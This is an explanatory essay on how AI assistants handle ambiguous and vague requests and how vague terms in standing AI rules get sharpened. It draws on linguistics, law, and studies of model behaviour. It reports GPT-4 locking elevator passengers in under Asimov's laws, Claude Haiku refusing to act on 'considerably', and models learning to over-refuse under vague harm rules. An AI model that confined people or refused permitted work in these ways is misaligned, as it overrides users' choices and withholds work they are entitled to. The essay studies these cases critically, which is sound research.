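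Researchers have since used AmbiEnt to study models newer than GPT-4. In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) gave models its ambiguous sentences and clearer rewrites, then calculated the average difference in the models' activations between the two. Adding this difference to a model's activations as it ran made the model more likely to call a sentence ambiguous, especially when the sentence was ambiguous. The effect was weak, but it suggests that models have some internal signal of ambiguity, though they may not use it much. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) found that many models performed close to chance on tasks about ambiguous Chinese, and that the tasks remained hard even when models could reason before answering.

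Saparina and Lapata's experiments are closer to the situation of an assistant with a request to carry out. They used questions put to databases, including the kind about horror films, and questions asked in conversations about a short text. The model had to reply with up to five readings, each with its own answer. The strictest measure was how often it found every valid answer to an ambiguous question:

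| Model | Database questions | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, instructions only | 3.8% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3 235B, instructions only | 18.3% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.4 at high effort, instructions only | 16.0% | not tested |
| Qwen3 4B after special training | 74.1% | 61.0% |

The special training was reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many replies and a scoring rule rewards the better ones. For ambiguous questions, the reward was the share of valid answers the model had found. For unambiguous questions, it was the share of the model's answers that were right, so needless alternatives lowered the score. The training needed only a list of acceptable answers, so nobody had to write out the readings.

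A small model with the right training did much better than GPT-5.4, a far more capable model released in March 2026. GPT-5.4 found about half of the valid answers on average, and since most of these questions had two or three, it often found just one. The trained model had the advantage of practising on questions from the same collection. On a different collection of database questions, it found every answer 49% of the time, compared with 38% for the much larger Qwen3 model with instructions alone.

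The mix of training questions strongly affected the results. Saparina and Lapata trained the model on three ambiguous questions for every unambiguous one. When they kept the original mix, in which most questions had a single answer, the share of database questions for which the model found every answer fell from 74.1% to 9.2%. The model had learned that one answer was normally enough. General-purpose models may commit to one reading for a similar reason, although this experiment can't show that.

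One way to estimate probabilities for Bayes' rule is to ask a model the same question many times and count the share of replies that follow each reading. Another of Saparina and Lapata's results suggests caution with this method. They sampled ten replies per question from the untrained 4B model, without mentioning ambiguity, and the ten replies never covered all the readings of any ambiguous database question. If all ten replies follow reading B, this may reflect only the model's tendency to produce B rather than how likely B is to be the intended reading.

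Models that aren't told a request is ambiguous mostly pick one reading and answer at once. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, observed this in Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which newer models have since overtaken. A simulated user had one reading in mind and corrected the model if it assumed another. On database questions from the source Saparina and Lapata also used, the models avoided both wrong assumptions and needless or repeated questions in only 36% to 38% of conversations.

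That result is less bad than it sounds, because Dutta and colleagues ran each of 1,141 questions once for every reading, which made 2,689 conversations. A model that always answers a given question the same way can be right at the first attempt in at most 42% of them, however good its judgement. Real users' meanings aren't spread so evenly. If nine people in ten mean the same thing by a phrase, a model that guesses will do much better than it does in this test. The test measures how often guessing fails when the readings are equally common, but not how well models can tell which reading is most likely.

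### Answering under several readings

When a user asks for information, the assistant may be able to answer every reading instead of choosing one. In one of Saparina and Lapata's examples, a user reading about the history of Silesia, a region of central Europe, asks when Bohemia ruled it and then asks, "What other state ruled it?" This could refer to the state before Bohemia (Greater Moravia), the one after it (the early Polish state) or the ruler in the fourteenth century (the Holy Roman Empire). Three short answers, each labelled with its reading, would let the user find the right one more easily than a paragraph that ran them together.

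An assistant can answer several readings at once when the answers are few and short. An extra answer is worth including if the chance that the user wants it, multiplied by the loss from leaving it out, is greater than the trouble of reading it. If the trouble is rated 1 and the loss 20, the assistant should include any reading with a probability above 5%. For a page-long answer the trouble might be 10, and the reading would have to be more likely than not.

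Models that list readings also tend to list too many. On conversation questions that had only one correct answer, about 41% of the answers from Saparina and Lapata's trained model matched it, and the rest were superfluous or wrong. For database questions, the figure was about 75%. In reply to a request for horror films and thrillers, the model gave five interpretations, four of which meant the same thing. Saparina and Lapata argue that too many readings are better than a silent wrong guess when safety is at stake, which seems right. But they did not study which kind of reply users prefer, so their work doesn't show how many extra readings people would tolerate.

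Asking for a simpler reply can hide that the model guessed which reading the user meant. When Ellinger and Groh told models to use simple language, about 97% of the replies to questions like the one about the helicopter and the owl were straightforward answers, without hedging or a clarifying question. The share of correct replies fell sharply.

Serving several readings is harder when the user requests an action, because the assistant can't both delete this morning's staging records and keep them. It can still prepare for both readings. For example, before deleting anything, it could list the old records and the recent staging records separately, with a count for each. A user who expected to lose 300 records will notice if the second list has 9,000.

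### When two people hold different readings

The English contract case *Raffles v Wichelhaus* (1864) involved two meanings, neither of them a mistake, whereas the earlier examples had one speaker with one meaning to find. Raffles agreed to sell the buyers 125 bales of cotton, to arrive from Bombay on a ship called the Peerless. Two ships of that name sailed from Bombay, one in October and the other in December. The buyers said they had meant the October ship. When Raffles offered them cotton from the December ship, they refused it and he sued.

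The court decided for the buyers without giving reasons. Lawyers usually cite the case for the principle that there is no contract if the two sides attach different meanings to an ambiguous term and neither has reason to know what the other means. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes later argued that the two sides had *said* different things, not merely meant different things, because a ship's name stands for one particular ship each time someone uses it.

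An assistant could easily end up in a similar position. Suppose two managers agree in a shared document to "delete the old test and staging records" and give it to the assistant. One meant all the staging records, and the other meant only the old ones. Bayes' rule can help estimate what each manager meant, but even a perfect estimate would not show what they had agreed about the recent staging records, because they had no agreement on those. The assistant can delete the old records, which both managers want gone, and leave the recent staging records until the managers settle the question. Raffles and his buyers had no such common ground, since cotton on one ship was no use to a party expecting it on the other.

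The managers might not discover the disagreement on their own. If the assistant asks "Shall I delete the old test and staging records?", both will say yes, just as both sides in 1864 would have confirmed that the cotton was coming on the Peerless. The assistant should instead ask whether to keep this week's staging records.

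## Sharpening a vague term

Once the assistant has worked out that "bank" means the place with the cash machine, it still has to sharpen "quiet" by deciding how much noise is acceptable for the dinner. Measuring the noise in each dining room may not be enough to set that limit.

### Why there may be no hidden answer

*Vagueness & Discourse Dynamics* describes a row of a hundred bottles priced from $1 to $100, in which the $50 bottle is a borderline case. Someone who knows every price and speaks perfect English still can't settle whether that bottle is expensive. The mathematician Émile Borel had a similar view of heaps. According to Égré, Borel wrote in 1907 that the question of whether something is a heap is "badly put" if one insists on a yes or no.

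Epistemicists think a vague word has a sharp boundary, and that we just can't discover where it is. As MacFarlane presents their case, most of us don't know the current air pressure, though it has a definite value, and we could be just as ignorant of where red turns into orange. We can also have a precise height in mind without knowing it in metres, as when we say "at least as tall as the Empire State Building". The building fixes the height in that case, but nothing comparable fixes one for "tall", and epistemicists can say only that our use of the word somehow does.

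MacFarlane himself thinks vagueness is a kind of indecision. Someone who calls a restaurant quiet expresses a belief about how loud it is and also a plan about where to draw the line, and the plan may be unfinished. If he is right, an assistant that wonders whether 68 decibels is quiet may have a decision to make, which further research into the meaning of "quiet" won't settle.

A vague term doesn't always need a cut-off. MacFarlane imagines a chemist in front of a row of test tubes between 10 and 25 cm high. If the chemist says "The tall test tube contains hydrofluoric acid", the chemist's assistant can tell that this means the tallest one without knowing where "tall" begins. But where "tall" begins does matter if the chemist says "Some of the tall test tubes contain hydrofluoric acid". Similarly, an AI assistant that needs only one quiet restaurant can rank the candidates and choose one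 of the quietest, but one that has to list every quiet restaurant in town needs a cut-off.

Ranking works only if the differences are large enough to matter. Kennedy observes in *The Sorites Paradox in Linguistics* that "the tall one" can pick out a person of 1.75 m standing next to one of 1.5 m, but not next to one of 1.745 m. A user who asks for "the quiet one" of two restaurants whose noise levels differ by half a decibel probably has some other difference in mind, such as live music.

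### What makes one sharpening better than another

The purpose of a request is usually the best guide to where a vague term's boundary should go. In *Shifting Sands*, Graff (2000) imagines that Smith needs enough grains of coffee for some purpose. If Smith wants a drink, it is hard to believe that a single grain could make the difference between enough and not enough. But if Smith wants the coffee to tip a finely calibrated balance with twenty quarters on the other side, a single grain easily could.

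A purpose can therefore supply a sharp boundary that the word lacks. If one member of the team can follow a conversation only below 60 decibels, the assistant should use that as the limit. Most purposes are less exact, and Graff argues that the vagueness of our words comes from the vagueness of our interests. Someone who just wants to chat over dinner may have no exact limit, but an assistant that knows about the chat should still check the noise at the tables on a Friday evening, not at lunchtime or in the street.

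A sharpening also has to agree with the clear cases. A limit of 40 decibels would exclude a plainly quiet dining room at 45, and a limit of 90 would include a nightclub. These limits are mistakes, whereas 64 and 66 are both defensible.

When several limits are defensible, a simple one is better because the user can remember and check it, so there is little reason to choose 64.7 over 65. But a simple rule is still a bad one if it gets clear cases wrong. For example, defining "quiet" as "quieter than average" would classify some nightclubs as quiet on a street of nightclubs. Kennedy raises a related objection to defining "tall" as "taller than average". If Kim is 90 cm tall and Lee is 89.5 cm, Kim is above the average for the pair, but it would be odd to say that Kim is tall compared to Lee.

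Some vague words have a natural precise meaning. "Straight" can mean perfectly straight, and "empty" can mean containing nothing. Kennedy's test for such words is whether "completely" can modify them, as in "completely empty" but not "completely big". An assistant told to delete the empty folders can reasonably delete those with no files in them, but if it is told to delete the big folders, it has no similarly obvious cutoff.

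Finally, the assistant has to be consistent. If it counts a restaurant at 66 decibels as quiet, it must count one at 64 as quiet too, at least when noise is all that matters. It should also keep the same limit from one day to the next unless the purpose has changed. Consistency matters more when the word applies to many cases, as in a standing rule for an AI model.

### The threshold model

Between the clear cases, some rooms are safer bets than others, and a simple model can put numbers on this. "Tall" means "taller than *t*", where the threshold *t* is uncertain. The probability that someone counts as tall is then the probability that the threshold lies below their height:

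> P(x counts as tall) = P(*t* < height of x)

Égré gives *t* a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. Someone of exactly 180 cm counts as tall with probability 0.5. A height of 175 cm is one standard deviation below the centre, and about 16% of a normal distribution lies below that point, so someone of 175 cm counts as tall with probability 0.16. The probability is 0.84 at 185 cm and about 0.98 at 190 cm.

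The model also keeps judgments consistent, because the same threshold applies to everyone. A man of 185 cm counts as tall while a man of 175 cm does not if *t* falls between their heights, which has probability 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68. The shorter man can never count as tall while the taller man does not. An assistant that judged each man independently, with the same probabilities, would make that mistake in 0.16 × 0.16, or about 3%, of cases.

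The figure of 0.16 measures uncertainty about the standard for "tall", not the degree to which a man of 175 cm is tall. If MacFarlane is right, *t* may have no true value to be uncertain about, but an assistant can still use the model to predict where people will draw the line. For "quiet", the assistant can estimate how likely a given room is to satisfy the user.

The linguist Daniel Lassiter and the psychologist Noah Goodman developed a fuller version of the model to explain how a listener can learn anything from a vague word. Suppose we know that Safia is 175, 180 or 185 cm tall and think each equally likely. Somebody then tells us that Safia is tall. Applying Bayes' rule with Égré's figures of 0.16, 0.5 and 0.84 gives:

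| Safia's height | Before | After "Safia is tall" | After "Safia is taller than 178 cm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 cm | 33% | 11% | 0% |
| 180 cm | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| 185 cm | 33% | 56% | 50% |

The precise statement rules out 175 cm and leaves the other two heights equally likely. The vague one rules out no heights but makes greater heights more likely, which is how Égré explains why vague words are informative.

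In Lassiter and Goodman's model, the listener doesn't need to start with a bell curve for the threshold. The listener works out the height and the threshold together:

> P(height, *t* | "tall") ∝ P("tall" | height, *t*) × P(height) × P(*t*)

P("tall" | height, *t*) is the probability that a speaker who wants to be informative would say "tall", given that height and threshold. Suppose the speaker is describing one of ten people. If all ten are above the threshold, hearing "tall" doesn't help the listener identify the person. If none of them is, the speaker can't truthfully say it. If three are, the word raises the listener's chance of picking the right person from one in ten to one in three. The listener therefore favours fairly high thresholds that some people still pass, and these depend on the heights in the group. The same reasoning gives "quiet" a stricter limit among libraries than among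 restaurants.

*Pragmatic reasoning and semantic convention* compared models of this kind with people's judgments and found that the models predict what people take a sentence to communicate better than they predict whether people judge it to be true. The models are therefore more useful for inferring what sort of room the user wants than for deciding whether a room counts as quiet.

### When it is unclear which qualities count

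A threshold needs a scale, and some vague words don't specify one. Égré's examples are "good" and "intelligent", which leave open what qualities matter and how to weigh them. Suppose one restaurant scores 9 for food and 5 for service, and another scores 6 for food and 9 for service. If food has 70% of the weight, the first restaurant wins by 7.8 to 6.9. If the two qualities have equal weight, the second wins by 7.5 to 7.

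Moving a threshold never changes how the options rank. A stricter decibel limit may shorten the list of quiet restaurants, but it leaves them in the same order. An assistant asked for a good restaurant should therefore establish what the user cares about before deciding how good is good enough. "Quiet" can also need clarifying. If one restaurant has loud music and few customers while another has no music and a noisy party, the assistant needs to know which kind of noise matters to the user.

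*Let Me Clarify* examined this second kind of openness with descriptions of school essays, such as "the ideas should be well argued". The researchers asked people to write down how they would interpret or measure each description, and asked others to rate its softness, or openness to different interpretations. The final sample had 62 participants and covered 50 descriptions. Descriptions that drew a larger number of distinct interpretations were rated softer, with a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement. The two people who sorted the interpretations into groups roughly agreed on how many groups there were but often disagreed about what belonged in each, as one would expect if the interpretations shade into one another.

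Further explanation did not always narrow a description down. Participants read short dialogues in which a speaker explained what they wanted, and rated the description's softness again after each turn. When the speaker kept adding useful detail, softness fell by about two points on a five-point scale. In dialogues where the speaker contradicted an earlier statement, softness fell from 3.0 to 2.0 and then rose to 3.5. An assistant therefore can't assume that a user who has answered three questions has a clearer request than one who has answered none.

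The researchers also built a system, Attrify, that estimates softness by having a language model generate ten ways to measure a description and checking how much they differ. If they differ widely, Attrify asks the user a question. Otherwise it proposes a small program to score the essays, and the user can accept or reject the program. In a trial with 32 people, the researchers compared Attrify with an ordinary chat that could generate the same kind of program. They found no significant difference in how well people felt they could express what they meant or control the result, but Attrify produced fewer measures (8.8 per person, compared with 11.2) and fewer near-duplicates.

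The programs were often crude. Of those the researchers reran on a sample of essays, 63% relied on fixed lists of words, and 38% gave more than half the essays a score of zero. One participant complained of the system's "fundamental absence of taste". A user might accept a measure called "creativity" without realising that it counts adjectives. Turning a vague description into a number makes it precise, but the number may measure the wrong thing.

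### How a remark can set a standard

Users often reveal their standards without stating them. In *The Dynamics of Vagueness*, Barker (2002) imagines a party where everyone can see how tall Richard Feynman is. A visitor asks what counts as tall in this country, and the host replies, "Around here, Feynman is tall." The visitor can already see Feynman's height, so the reply tells them something about how people there use "tall".

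In Barker's worked example, Feynman is 181 cm tall and the visitor thinks the standard for "tall" might be 184, 182, 180 or 178 cm. The host's remark that Feynman is tall rules out 184 and 182, because he would not be tall by those standards. If the visitor instead knew that the standard was 180 cm but had never seen Feynman, the same remark would convey that Feynman was taller than that. Most remarks of this kind convey something about both the standard and the person's height.

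An assistant can use the same reasoning with "quiet". Suppose it thinks the user's upper limit is about 68 decibels, with a standard deviation of 4, so a room at 68 has an even chance of counting as quiet. The user then mentions that the restaurant they went to last month was quiet, and the assistant knows it measured 66. This rules out every limit below 66. The remaining limits originally had a total probability of 0.69, and those above 68 had a probability of 0.50, so the chance that a room at 68 counts as quiet rises to 0.50 / 0.69, or 72%. If the user adds that a place at 72 decibels was not quiet, the chance falls to about 64%.

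Comparisons and measurements don't help in this way. Barker points out that a listener learns nothing about what counts as tall from "Bill is taller than Feynman" or "Bill is six feet tall." If the user says that the Thai restaurant is quieter than the Italian one, the assistant can rank them, but both might still be too loud.

A standard also applies only to a particular class of things. Barker's example is "Give this tall glass to that short basketball player", which makes sense even though the player is much taller than the glass. The speaker can't then deny that a taller glass is tall, but can use a different standard for people. Similarly, a remark about last month's restaurant shows little about what the user would call a quiet hotel room.

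The assistant's remarks can set a standard too, but only if the user knows enough to object. If the assistant says it has found a quiet restaurant, a user who has never been there will just assume it is quiet. The user can reply that the restaurant is too loud if the assistant says that the room reaches about 68 decibels on Fridays, or that it is about as loud as last month's restaurant.

### How language models turn vague words into numbers

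Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, tested how a language model acts on vague words. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, set the percentage of time that architects in a simulated firm spent on each of three tasks. Tabach asked it to increase the time for innovation, describing the increase with one of ten words, from "slightly" to "drastically", and ran the experiment 6,620 times.

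In the simplest version, the instruction was "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation", or the same sentence with another of the ten words. The model's median answers took only five values. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all produced a median of 50%, while "drastically" and "dramatically" both produced 70%. The medians for the other words fell between these, except for "moderately", which produced 45%, less than "slightly". Tabach suggests that the model may have taken "moderately" as a call for restraint. These figures are from runs with the model's randomness set to zero. With more randomness, the answers varied more, but the ten words still produced only six different medians.

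Haiku had no information about how much time the architects were already spending on innovation, so "slightly more" had no starting point, and the instruction was underspecified as well as vague. Tabach also didn't test a plain instruction to spend more time on innovation. Haiku might choose 50% for any request that doesn't sound urgent.

In most of the runs, Tabach did give the current share, which ranged from 0% to 89%. Overall, the starting share then mattered far more than the word, accounting for 78% of the variation in the results' rank order, compared with 8% for the word. (These figures come from separate tests, so they can't be added.) When the starting share was 25% or less, however, the word accounted for 65% of the variation and the starting share for only 13%. Stronger words led to shares about 40 percentage points higher than weaker ones when the architects started at 0% or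 5%. When they started at 75%, all ten words led to 80%.

Some of this is sensible, since a share of 75% leaves little room for a drastic increase. The results at 89% are harder to defend. In 121 of 300 runs, Haiku made no change at all, usually explaining that the shares had to add up to 100%. Whether it acted depended almost entirely on the word:

| Word | Runs with no change, out of 30 |
|---|---|
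| slightly, marginally, somewhat, mildly, moderately | 0 each |
| considerably, substantially, significantly | 30 each |
| dramatically | 29 |
| drastically | 2 |

"Drastically" usually moved the share to about 91%. According to Tabach, Haiku took it to mean "as much as possible", which it could still do, but took "considerably" to require a bigger increase than there was room for. A user who asked for a considerable increase would get no increase, even though asking for a slight one would have worked. Most such users would probably have preferred a small increase and a note about the limit.

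The experiment tested one model on one invented task, and tested only increases. Tabach also chose and ranked the words without checking the ranking with human subjects. People might not distinguish between "somewhat" and "mildly" either, so the five medians don't show that Haiku understands these words less well than we do. The gap between "dramatically" and "drastically" near the limit is stronger evidence of a problem, because it's hard to imagine a user intending it.

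Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2025), in *VAQUUM*, collected human judgments for the words "few", "a few", "some", "many" and "a lot of". They showed 203 people pictures containing between 2 and 100 objects and asked them to rate the accuracy of sentences such as "There are many horses in the image". As the number of objects increased, the 20,300 ratings rose gradually for "many" and "a lot of" and fell gradually for the other three. The size of the objects had a smaller effect. The number and size of the objects, together with differences between participants and between kinds of object, explained about half the variation in the ratings.

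Wong and colleagues compared the human ratings with results from five openly available models that can process pictures, all of them now old. Two of the models followed the human pattern moderately well when the researchers measured how likely they were to *produce* each sentence. When they asked the same models to *rate* the sentences from 0 to 100, most scores were close to one end of the scale, and "some" was acceptable for almost any number of objects. So asking a model whether 68 decibels is quiet may not reveal the limit it would use when choosing a restaurant, and the restaurants it chooses are better evidence of that limit.

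### Finding a quiet restaurant

The simplest approach for an assistant is to stick to clear cases. If the user's limit is around 68 decibels with a standard deviation of 4, a room at 58 counts as quiet with a probability above 99%. If a restaurant that quiet has a table on Friday, the assistant doesn't have to decide whether one at 68 is quiet enough. This is harder when the instruction covers every item on a list. If the user asks it to remove the noisy restaurants from the team's list of favourites, the assistant could remove the obvious ones and leave the doubtful ones for the user to check. "Clear" is itself vague, as Barker notes of "clearly tall", but a mistake about which cases are clear does little harm if the assistant leaves a generous margin.

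When there are too many doubtful cases to leave aside, the assistant can pick a threshold and state it, such as "I counted a restaurant as quiet if it was under 65 decibels on a weekend evening." It should include what it measured, since a limit of 65 decibels at lunchtime would be just as exact but much less useful. Users can also spot odd choices like Haiku's when they see the number, so someone who asked for "slightly more" and saw 50% could correct it at once.

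The assistant can also scale the word's meaning to the context, as people do without thinking. "I just brushed my teeth" suggests minutes, while "I just celebrated my birthday" can be true for days. Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues (2025), in *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials*, collected ratings of such sentences from native English speakers. A model with one meaning for each phrase and one timescale for each event fit the ratings about as well as a model with a separate curve for every combination of phrase and event. The fitted values imply that "some time ago" suits toothbrushing best after about 12 hours and a marriage after nearly three and a half years.

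For the dinner, scaling means comparing restaurants with other restaurants on a Friday evening. Scaling can go too far. If every restaurant near the bank is above 74 decibels, the least noisy one is quiet only by comparison, and the team may still have to shout. The assistant could offer that one and say how loud it is, or suggest a quieter place further away. If it only reported that no quiet restaurant exists, it would repeat Haiku's behaviour at 89%.

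The assistant can also ask the user for an example or a limit. Few people know what 65 decibels sounds like, so an example is usually easier to give. "Was the place you went to last month quiet enough?" is quick to answer and, by Barker's reasoning, rules out a range of possible limits. If the user says that it was quiet but the music was annoying, the assistant also learns which kind of noise to check for. Asking for a number makes more sense when the purpose depends on one, for instance if the team plans to record the after-dinner speeches with a microphone that doesn't work well above 60 decibels.

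## Vague terms in standing rules for AI models

A user who wants a quiet restaurant can settle what "quiet" means by naming a limit, because it is their dinner. A developer that gives an AI model the rule "Do not give harmful advice" won't be there to settle what "harmful" means when the model applies it. Suppose a healthy adult asks the model to plan a three-day fast. Skipping breakfast is harmless and fasting for two months is dangerous, but three days may be a borderline case. The model will probably respond the same way to thousands of others who ask the same thing, so how it sharpens "harmful" acts as a policy on fasting.

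In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary elevator and told it to follow Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure people or to let them come to harm through inaction. A passenger told GPT-4 that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple who seemed not to know this asked for the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in the elevator for their own safety. Told later that some time had passed, it let them out, reasoning that keeping them there might now do more harm than good. The law doesn't specify how much risk counts as harm, so GPT-4 set its own threshold and later changed it.

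### What changes when an instruction becomes a rule

When a standing rule contains a vague term, the user is not the only person entitled to decide what it covers. Someone who asks a model for help planning a fast has a strong claim to decide what risks to take with their own body. But the developer is responsible for what its model does, and a fourteen-year-old could send the same message. A rule against "harmful" help would not restrict anything if the model accepted every user's definition of the word.

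The cutoff for a vague term in a standing rule also has to stay the same for longer. An assistant can use a limit of 65 decibels for one team and 55 for another, because the teams want different things. But if a model refuses to write a fasting plan for one user on Monday and writes the same plan for a neighbour on Tuesday, the first user has a fair complaint. Courts stay consistent by following their earlier rulings, while legislatures and government agencies can still amend a rule that has worked badly.

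Finally, people need a way to object. The user who finds 65 decibels too loud can say so, but a user who gets a refusal usually can't see what definition of "harmful" led to it. He et al. point out that legal systems have appeals and published records to constrain interpretation, and that the usual methods of training AI models have nothing comparable.

Vague terms are a more serious problem when the rules are used in training. In *constitutional AI*, a method from Anthropic, developers write a list of principles called a constitution. A model criticises and revises its own answers using principles drawn at random from the list. A model then judges which of two answers better fits a principle, and further training rewards the kind of answer it prefers. If the judging model treats three-day fasts as harmful, the model being trained will learn to refuse to help with them, even though nobody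 wrote a rule about fasting.

### Narrowing a rule without sharpening it

Developers often try to fix a broad rule by adding detail. The philosopher Henry Richardson defended a method of this kind in *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems* (1990). Richardson thought that people can seldom deduce what to do from broad norms, and that weighing norms against each other by intuition gives others little to check. His alternative, *specification*, narrows a norm by adding details such as who should do something, when, how and to whom. Anything that falls under the narrower norm must also fall under the original. In *Specifying Specification* (2016), Paulo calls the method highly acclaimed.

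Narrowing the rule "Do not give harmful advice" to "Do not give harmful medical advice to users under 18" adds a subject and an audience but leaves "harmful" just as vague. The narrower rule still doesn't settle whether a model should help a seventeen-year-old skip lunch for a week.

The rule "Advice to fast for more than 48 hours without a doctor counts as harmful" settles borderline cases. This is sharpening, which makes a norm less vague. Specification makes a norm less general, and a developer who has done a lot of it may wrongly believe they have also sharpened the norm.

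Richardson's condition also can't justify a particular sharpening. The condition requires the narrower norm to cover only what the original covered, but nobody can show whether the original covered a borderline case. If a 50-hour fast is neither clearly harmful nor clearly harmless, the 48-hour rule might narrow the ban on harmful advice or extend it, so the developer needs some other reason for choosing 48 hours.

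### Interpretation and construction

Lawyers call this further step *construction*. Solum (2010), in *The Interpretation-Construction Distinction*, defines *interpretation* as discovering what a legal text means as a piece of language, and construction as giving the text legal effect. For example, the First Amendment to the US Constitution bars Congress from abridging the freedom of speech. It does not mention billboards, but American courts have used it to develop rules about them.

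Solum thinks interpretation can usually settle an ambiguity, because the context shows which sense the writer meant. He thinks vagueness always needs construction, because the correct interpretation of a vague text is still vague.

Two other legal scholars, John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport, disagree. They argue that even when it is doubtful whether a term applies, there is usually at least slightly more evidence for one answer, so an interpreter can choose that one. Solum replies that this misdescribes how words like "tall" work. Their argument has some force for an AI model, which might infer from its developer's other rules that the developer would probably forbid a three-day fast. But the model would be predicting what the developer would decide, and the developer may never have made that decision.

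A construction needs reasons that go beyond the language, such as the purpose of the rule or the value of letting adults run their own lives. This doesn't mean judges may follow their personal morality. Solum gives the example of a principle that courts should defer to elected politicians wherever the constitution is unclear. A developer could similarly tell its model to respect an adult's choice whenever the only doubtful risk is to that adult, or to take the more cautious course whenever children may be involved. People can argue about whether either principle is good, which they can't do if the model decides afresh in each conversation.

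How much construction a rule needs depends on how it is written. Solum calls the range of cases that the text does not settle the "construction zone". It is tiny for the rule that each state has two senators and very large for "freedom of speech". The rule "Do not give harmful advice" is much closer to "freedom of speech".

### When a rule is too vague to enforce

American courts refuse to enforce criminal laws that are too vague. Under this *void-for-vagueness* doctrine, a law must let ordinary people understand what it prohibits and must not encourage arbitrary enforcement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law* (2025). The Supreme Court treats the second requirement as more important. Courts struck down one law that made it a crime to gather on a sidewalk and behave in a way "annoying to persons passing by", because it left the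 police to decide what counted as annoying.

Most laws have some borderline cases, so that alone doesn't make a law void for vagueness. But a law can be void even if it clearly applies to some cases. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people whose earlier crimes had involved a "serious potential risk" of injury to others, even though some crimes plainly involve that risk. The Court has also struck down a requirement to show the police "credible and reliable" identification, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that a list of acceptable documents might have saved it.

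According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, vague laws also lead people to stay much further from the line than they need to, because they can't see where it is. Similarly, a model that loses reward in training whenever a judge calls its advice harmful might learn to refuse questions about skipping breakfast.

The courts' test for vagueness is itself rather unclear, so developers can't simply borrow it. Johnson (2023) argues that it hardly explains which laws the Supreme Court has struck down and gives little guidance for future cases. Arbitrary enforcement is also a concern for AI, and developers can measure it by having several models apply the same rule to the same conversation. If the models reach different verdicts, the outcome depends on which model is judging.

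### How often models disagree about a rule

He and colleagues measured this with *entropy*, a standard measure of how mixed a set of outcomes is. Each member of a panel judges whether a reply complies with a rule. If *p* is the share who think it does, the entropy of their judgments is:

> H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

The entropy is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the panel splits evenly. On a panel of twelve, one dissenter gives an entropy of 0.41 and three give 0.81.

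In their first experiment, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for its model Claude in 2023. Five openly available models, now old, applied the rules to real conversations between people and a chatbot. For 20 of the rules, the models were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that replies must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they disagreed in over 85%. Occasional errors could produce disagreement in about half of the conversations if each model independently departed from the usual answer 13% of the time, but they would not easily explain a rate above 85%.

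Disagreement generally fell when the researchers told all five models to interpret a rule the same way, such as keeping to its narrow wording or following its broad purpose. They tried twelve such strategies, adapted from principles judges use, on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. Some strategies worked much better for one rule than for another.

The second experiment changed the rules themselves. This time a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, played all twelve interpreters by following each strategy in turn. A smaller model proposed new wordings, and the researchers looked for ones that lowered the entropy. They tested the results on 5,000 conversations that had played no part in the rewriting. The table shortens the wording of the rules:

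| Original rule for replies | Revised rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
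| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The average would be 0.413 if one of twelve interpreters dissented in every conversation, and 0.033 if one dissented in about one conversation in twelve.

These are large improvements, but it isn't clear that they come from making any term more precise. Most conversations with a chatbot have nothing to do with torture. It is hard to say whether a cake recipe "discourages and opposes" torture, but it obviously doesn't promote torture. So the revised rule may produce agreement mainly by making irrelevant conversations easy to judge, while "cruelty" remains as vague as before. The revised rule is also weaker, because a reply that describes torture without comment could satisfy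 it and still break the original.

He and colleagues had seven people compare the old and new wordings, and most of them saw no substantial change of meaning in the revisions in the table. But the researchers accept that agreement among judges doesn't guarantee that a rule does what its author intended. For example, if every reply plainly broke a rule, the judges would all agree and the rule's entropy would be zero.

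### Disagreement about how rules combine

Even precise principles can leave a decision open if nobody has specified which take priority. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) studied constitutions that language models had written to explain people's choices between pairs of answers. They use the term *executor* for whatever turns the list of principles into a choice. One executor was a language model that read the whole list and picked an answer. Another checked which answer each principle favoured and picked the one with the most votes.

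Given the same principles, these two executors picked the same answer 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement rose to 78% when the researchers used a procedure that discarded poor principles and rewrote doubtful ones. If a constitution tells a model to be brief, to be friendly and to warn of danger, a short, cheerful fasting plan without a warning wins two to one with one vote per principle. But a model reading the list might well decide that the warning matters more. The constitution is underspecified about which principles take priority, and a better definition of "danger" wouldn't settle that.

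The researchers also tested whether different models interpreted a single principle in the same way. When two models both judged that a principle applied to a pair of answers, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72% to 73% of the time, and the improved procedure made no significant difference. One model, asked twice, made the same choice only 80.5% of the time. So the models did interpret the principles differently, but much of their disagreement would also appear between two runs of the same model.

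### Telling indecision from disagreement

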